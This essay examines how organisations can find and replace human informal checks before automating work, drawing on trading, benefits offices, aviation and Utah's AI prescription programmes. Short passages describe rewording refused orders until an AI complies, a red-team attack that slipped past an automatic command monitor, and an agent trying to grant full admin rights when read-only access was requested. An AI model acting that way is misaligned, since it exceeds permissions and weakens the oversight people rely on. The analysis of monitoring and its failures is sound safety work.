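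The same uniformity could help if the AI systems refused. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to refuse unlawful orders, especially when the agents work for a government. If a system refused 95 per cent of unlawful orders and its copies behaved alike, an unlawful plan would have only a 5 per cent chance of being carried out, however many copies it needed. Unlike the Chicago trader who kept quiet about his neighbour, the system would also have no career to protect and no colleagues who might punish it.

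However, a leader whose order is refused can reword it and try again. If each new wording has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts works is 64 per cent. Asking 20 soldiers in turn is much riskier, because the first one may warn the others. A leader who controls how the system is trained could also remove the restriction, or change the law before giving the order. Law-following AI can therefore replace human refusal only if someone outside the leader's control can check what the system will refuse and report attempts to get around it.

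The other limit of a system that refuses only illegal orders is that many acts are lawful but wrong. Rival banks saw Citigroup's 2004 bond sale this way. The system will carry out such acts when ordered to, whereas a clerk can refuse.

### Better judgement, shared mistakes

The selling program in the Flash Crash responded only to trading volume. Current AI models can take in much more. A bank could give a model the customer's past orders and the day's news, and ask whether a new order makes sense. Anthropic's automatic check already does something similar with commands. In one case, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, but the agent tried to grant full administrative control. The check caught the mismatch, as a careful colleague might have, while a fixed numerical limit would not have.

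Earlier safeguards could test only for problems that somebody had anticipated, but a language model can flag a problem its designers never thought of. This weakens one of the main lessons of the trading floor. A model can also review every action without getting tired, but it doesn't catch everything. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked Anthropic's check with specially designed examples, and the check still missed 7 per cent of them after Anthropic improved it.

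Whether many such models would make a market safer also depends on how they react to each other. Economists have studied this with a simple game. A share is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, and each trader receives a private hint that is right 70 per cent of the time. The first trader gets a good hint and buys, which raises the price from $50 to $70. The second gets a bad hint, which cancels out the good one, so the share is worth $50 to this trader, who should sell at $70. A trader who ignores the bad hint and buys because somebody else did is herding.

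Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran this kind of experiment with financial professionals in 2009. Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, repeated it with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025). The models relied more on their private hints and herded less than the professionals. In a version of the game where following others can be profitable, the researchers could make the models herd by telling them to maximise profits.

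Experiments on price bubbles support the same conclusion. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning and colleagues had language models trade an asset whose true value the models could calculate. In the same setting, people usually bid the price far above that value before it crashes. The models mostly kept the price close to the true value, with only small bubbles. They also differed less from each other than people do.

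That last finding matters because traders can all make the same mistake without copying anyone. Suppose 100 people read a news report and each has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding it. About ten will sell by mistake, and the other 90 can buy from them. If 100 copies of one model read the report, they may all understand it 90 per cent of the time and all misunderstand it 10 per cent of the time. Both groups average ten mistakes, but only the copies can all try to sell at once.

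Herding experiments are not designed to detect this, because each trader receives a different hint. In a real market, thousands of copies could read the same news report at the same moment. Choosing models from different companies may help less than hoped. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that, on one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar mistakes.

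AI traders may well be calmer than people on most days and still fail at the same time on a bad day. The firms that withdrew in the Flash Crash had different owners and programs, but many of them stopped buying for the same reasons. Nobody has yet observed a large market where most traders were language models, so the size of this risk is unknown.

### Where trading is a poor guide

A mistaken trade is unusually easy to undo because an exchange can cancel it. A government can cancel a debt too, but it can't give back the years someone spent fighting it. An AI agent that deletes the only copy of a file or publishes private data may cause harm that nobody can reverse. Pausing before such actions is therefore worth more than it was on the trading floor, where somebody could usually repair the damage.

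Markets also record the price and time of every trade, so researchers can see within days whether spreads have widened. A benefits office has no equivalent measure. Michigan's error rates became public after Sander Levin, a member of Congress, asked for an inquiry. An organisation that removes its caseworkers could lose a valuable check and notice only the lower costs, unless it deliberately looks for the loss.

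Floor traders often had their own money at stake, which gave them a strong reason to pay attention. A trader who misheard a price could lose a month's income and know it by the evening, whereas a caseworker who wrongly accuses somebody may never find out. People in such jobs might therefore catch fewer errors than floor traders did, and less oversight might be lost by automating their work. But having money at stake also gave traders reasons to cheat customers and to stop buying in a crash, while most caseworkers gain nothing from a claimant's misfortune.

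The scale of the work also differs. Exchanges now handle far too many messages for people to check, but Michigan and Australia automated decisions that people had been making at a manageable pace. Both could have kept people on the doubtful cases if they had been willing to pay for it. Many offices now considering AI are in the same position.

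## How to find and replace informal checks before removing people

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel told AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, about Danish health managers who bought an expensive computer system, expecting doctors to dictate their own notes. The managers began by dismissing nearly all the secretaries, but about two years later they had to hire many secretaries back to get the system working. If they had waited ten years, they might have found nobody left who knew the job.

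An organisation can lower that risk by working in this order:

1. Watch people do the job, and log every query, delay, refusal and correction.
2. Sort the entries by what they prevent.
3. For each check worth keeping, choose a replacement, put somebody in charge of it and decide how to test it.
4. Run the automated process alongside the people.
5. Remove the people in stages, and keep a way to bring them back.

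Nobody seems to have tested this procedure as a whole, but there is evidence for several of its parts.

### Watching the work

Safety researchers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is what people assume about how a job should be done, from work-as-done, which is what actually happens (HindSight, an air traffic safety magazine, 2017). The Chicago Board of Trade's 1987 account of an order's path, which left out any clerk phoning a customer about an odd order, was work-as-imagined.

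An observer has to sit with the staff, preferably for several weeks that include a busy one, because some checks happen only under pressure. A log should record what somebody noticed, what they did about it and what the error would probably have cost. It should also include the phone calls that turned out to be unnecessary, since they are part of the work the check involves.

Staff may hide their most useful informal checks from observers if they expect to be punished for them. The SEC accused NYSE specialists of misconduct for freezing the order software, a practice the exchange later made official.

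Aviation has dealt with this problem since the 1970s. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The US aviation regulator then set up a system for reporting near misses, and in 1976 NASA took over running it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

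These reports reveal kinds of problems nobody had thought to look for. They can't show how common each kind is, because pilots choose what to report. It is also hard to prove how many crashes the reporting system has prevented. But a near-miss report often explains what stopped the accident, which is the information a log of informal checks should record.

It also matters whom the designers ask. In January 2026, an AI service called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah under an agreement that waives some state rules. Perrone reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that the head of the state's medical licensing board and his colleagues learned of it from the news. The Utah Department of Commerce replies in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that the state adopted many of their suggestions.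 Even so, 11 of the board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the programme. The NYSE was more careful in its second attempt at automation. According to Beunza and Millo, it put floor members on the design team and appointed one person to represent the specialists' needs and another to represent the floor brokers'.

### Finding a replacement for a second pilot

The most thorough search for ways to replace informal checks concerns airline pilots. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one of the two pilots sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having both at the controls. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) examined the flight one situation at a time, from a fuel leak to an engine failure, and asked what the absent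 pilot would have contributed.

| What the second pilot does | Possible replacement | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Notices that the other pilot is ill or drowsy | Sensors, or visits by cabin crew | A colleague took 90 seconds on average in an older simulation. No single instrument detects every kind of impairment, and a visit every 15 minutes may come too late. |
| Checks the other pilot's decisions | Automatic checks | These would work only for predictable tasks. |
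| Helps in an emergency | Waking the sleeping pilot | Thinking can remain impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking. |

In one simulator exercise, the pilot flying alone made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport. The crew corrected it only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues found no adequate replacement for this kind of cross-check and concluded that nobody could currently show that having one pilot fly while the other rests is as safe as flying with two. The manufacturers had not given them details of the planned systems, so better replacements may exist. EASA has decided to focus on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots, and will consider removing one only if that technology proves beneficial there.

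The same exercise works in a benefits office, where an officer might phone an employer before accusing a claimant of fraud. The office could replace that call with a rule that no demand for money goes out until the employer has confirmed when the claimant worked. A manager who can stop the demands should own the rule, since a warning from someone without that power achieved little in Robodebt. To test the rule, the office could enter invented claims in which averaging income produces a false debt, and count how many demands the system prepares.

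### Count the losses as well as the errors

A replacement can catch more errors than people did and still lose more money overall, if it misses more of the expensive ones. In an invented example, an office makes 1,000 errors a year, of which 950 cost $100 each and 50 cost $50,000 each.

| Who checks | Small errors caught | Large errors caught | All errors caught | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
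| People | 60% | 60% | 60% | $1,038,000 |
| Software | 99% | 0% | 94% | $2,500,950 |
| Software, then people | 99.6% | 60% | 98% | $1,000,380 |

A manager who looked only at the share of errors caught would replace the people with software, and the office would lose almost $1.5 million more. The software would have to catch about 59 per cent of the large errors to match the people. Adding the software while keeping the people saves only about $38,000.

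This is why the log needs an estimate of how much harm each error would have caused. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* describes a similar practice, in which Doctronic rates the medical risk whenever its system and a physician disagree. After about three months, none of the reported disagreements was rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

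### When two checks miss the same errors

The last row of the table assumes that people catch 60 per cent of whatever the software misses. That may be too generous. If one check misses a fraction *a* of errors and another misses a fraction *b*, they both miss *ab* only if they fail independently, meaning that an error which gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the second. With a correlation of ρ between their failures, the fraction that both miss is

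ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

Two independent checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors together miss 1 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, they together miss 10 per cent, so the second check catches nothing that the first doesn't.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this correlation in AI models that judged which of two answers was better. On 400 test questions, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 per cent of the time on average. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If one such model judged 1,000 pairs and got 80 wrong, an independent second model with the same accuracy would disagree with about 74 of those mistakes, but a second model whose errors had a correlation of 0.56 with the first's would disagree with only about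 32.

Using models from different companies did not help in this test. The correlation was lower, at 0.42, among three of Google's Gemini models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, however, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, made more similar mistakes. When they used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Having a model check another from the same family is therefore risky, but switching to a rival company's model does not reliably fix the problem.

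Even a different kind of software may not provide an independent check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised grading model and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independence by adding five weaker, freely downloadable models to six leading ones, which raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence is of limited use if the extra judges are poor. The enlarged group's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok on their own.

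People's mistakes may not be independent of the software's. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers were less likely to refuse a dangerous command when the automatic check had missed it. A reviewer who sees only the software's summary will tend to miss what the software missed. A phone call to an employer is a much better second check because the employer knows something that is not in the file.

### Planting errors

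An organisation can find out what a check catches by planting errors and counting how many get through. Airports do this routinely, using software that adds the image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. Many countries require these tests, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

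Planted errors may also help people find real ones. People miss targets more often when targets are rare, for example when they appear in 2 per cent of images rather than 50, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in only 10 per cent of the 250 real displays. When the researchers added 50 planted Ts and pointed each one out afterwards, students found more of the real ones, with hardly any false alarms.

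The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and improved more on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they were drawn to shapes like the planted ones and did not search more of the display. An office that plants only typing mistakes may therefore improve its staff's ability to find typing mistakes more than their ability to find other errors.

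The planted errors also have to look real, and there must be enough of them. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a sample of the airport images, and the screeners found visible flaws in 24 per cent and unrealistic situations in 26 per cent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative set of images before judging anybody. If a clerk catches 6 of 10 planted errors, the clerk's true detection rate could plausibly be between 26 and 88 per cent. If the clerk catches 240 of 400, the range narrows to between 55 and 65 per cent.

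Asking reviewers how well they are doing is no substitute for testing them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a programming agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and they were often highly confident even when they missed them. A better display may not help. The one in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) let people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for using AI agents in drug development, sensibly concludes that human review needs testing like any other safeguard.

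### Running both, then removing people in stages

Utah's prescription programmes are an example of removing people in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the plan for Doctronic, whose system can renew about 190 medicines. Within each group of medicines, the company's physicians review the first 250 requests before prescriptions are issued and the next 1,000 after they are issued. The system then works alone unless its rules call for a clinician, although the state says physicians will still check a random sample.

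A second company, Nolla Health, has permission for its AI to issue new acne prescriptions. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, sets out its stages:

| Stage | Human review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand |
| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews a 10 per cent sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

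To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95 per cent agreement with physicians, no serious harm to patients and the state's written approval. These conditions are much better than a fixed date. But 95 per cent agreement could hide the kind of problem shown in the invented example, where the large errors were only 5 per cent of the total.

A physician's agreement with the AI is also only as informative as the physician's review. During Doctronic's first five months, the company's own physicians agreed with 91 per cent of its recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The state has since begun an independent review. A stricter test would have physicians decide before they see the AI's recommendation. It would also record what else they did during a renewal, such as noticing that a patient was overdue for a blood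 test. Nonalgorithmic asks what the slower process was doing besides renewing the prescription, which an agreement rate doesn't measure.

The best way to measure what people add is to decide at random which cases they review. Michigan's figures would have been far more informative if the unemployment agency had done this, and the closure of the NYSE's floor in 2020 was useful mainly because it happened to resemble such a trial. In Sweden, Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a randomised trial with about 80,000 women who came for breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each scan. In the other, AI software scored the scans, and those with lower scores went to a single radiologist. Results published in 2023 showed 6.1 detected cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the other, and the AI group required 44 per cent fewer readings.

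This is strong evidence that the second reader could be removed for most scans. It does not show that software could replace the remaining reader, because a radiologist still read every scan. An organisation can also continue random assignment after removing people. If one case in twenty still gets the old full review, staff stay in practice and the organisation can keep measuring what the new process misses.

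A plan for returning decisions to people needs a trigger set in advance and people who can take over in time. Utah can change or cancel Doctronic's programme if it misses its safety targets. Knight Capital had no preset rule for when to disconnect its router.

Drills can show whether a plan for bringing people back into the process works. When Rutten and colleagues' project rehearsed emergencies in a simulator, most participants had difficulty keeping to the rule that a newly woken pilot should wait before helping. Captains in particular found it unrealistic to stay out of the decisions. Reading the procedure would not have revealed this. Drills should also come as a surprise. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots handled emergencies well when they arose as in training, but much less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

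### What if people are not worth keeping?

Human reviewers can be slow and expensive, make mistakes of their own, and approve things out of habit, and the procedure should be able to reveal this. Testers should give reviewers correct cases as well as planted errors, to see how often they change a correct decision to a wrong one. Removing reviewers who catch almost nothing loses little, although giving them fewer cases and more information might work better.

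Cost may also be a reason to keep people on only some of the work. Suppose the 1,000 errors in the invented example are spread over 100,000 cases, and a human review costs $20. Reviewing every case after the software has run costs $2 million, more than the roughly $1.5 million of losses it prevents. Reviewing only the 10,000 cases with the most money at stake costs $200,000 and still prevents about $1.5 million of losses, if those cases contain all 50 large errors. The software can select these cases by the amount of money involved, without having to recognise errors.

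Rare failures are a harder problem, because they may not appear in any trial. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every way a flexible agent might fail before using it. As a rule of thumb, after *n* cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the risk could still be 6 in 1,000. Rutten and colleagues put the chance of sudden, complete incapacitation in older airline pilots at around one in a million. If that were the chance per flight, a trial of 100,000 flights would have a 90 per cent chance of including no case.

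Planted errors and drills help with rare failures that somebody can imagine. For those nobody can imagine, an organisation can only limit the damage, for instance by capping how much the system may do in an hour and by keeping the people who could take over. These measures cost money every year and may never have a visible benefit, so somebody will eventually propose cutting them.

Some informal checks came with privileges that should end. A log that records only that a pit trader absorbed a broker's mistake might omit that a customer later paid for the favour, so it should record who benefits from each check and who pays for it. Beunza and Millo report that when the NYSE ended the specialists' advance look at incoming orders in 2008, it also introduced subsidies to help them stay in business. A subsidy may be too high or too low, but unlike an advance look at orders, it has a price the exchange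 can compare with what it gets in return.
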